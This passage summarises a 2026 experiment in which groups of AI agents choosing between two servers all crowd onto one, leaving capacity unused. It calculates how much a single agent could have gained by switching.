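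A simpler experiment lets us calculate directly what one agent could gain. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, let agents choose between two servers. At one point, 12 agents had unfinished jobs. Server B could process two jobs per round, and server A had just recovered and could process six, but an outdated report still listed A as unavailable. Unless the instructions explained that A might recover, no agent based on GPT-6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5 tried it. When all 12 agents chose B, each had a one in six chance of success that round, while an agent that switched to A would have been certain to succeed.

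In another test, the agents saw a record of one successful request to A. All nine remaining Haiku agents then chose A, which could serve only six of them, and left B idle. Switching to B would have raised an agent's chance of success from two thirds to 100%. In both tests the agents behaved alike and wasted capacity, as a population at a poor equilibrium might, but a single agent could have gained a lot by changing its choice.
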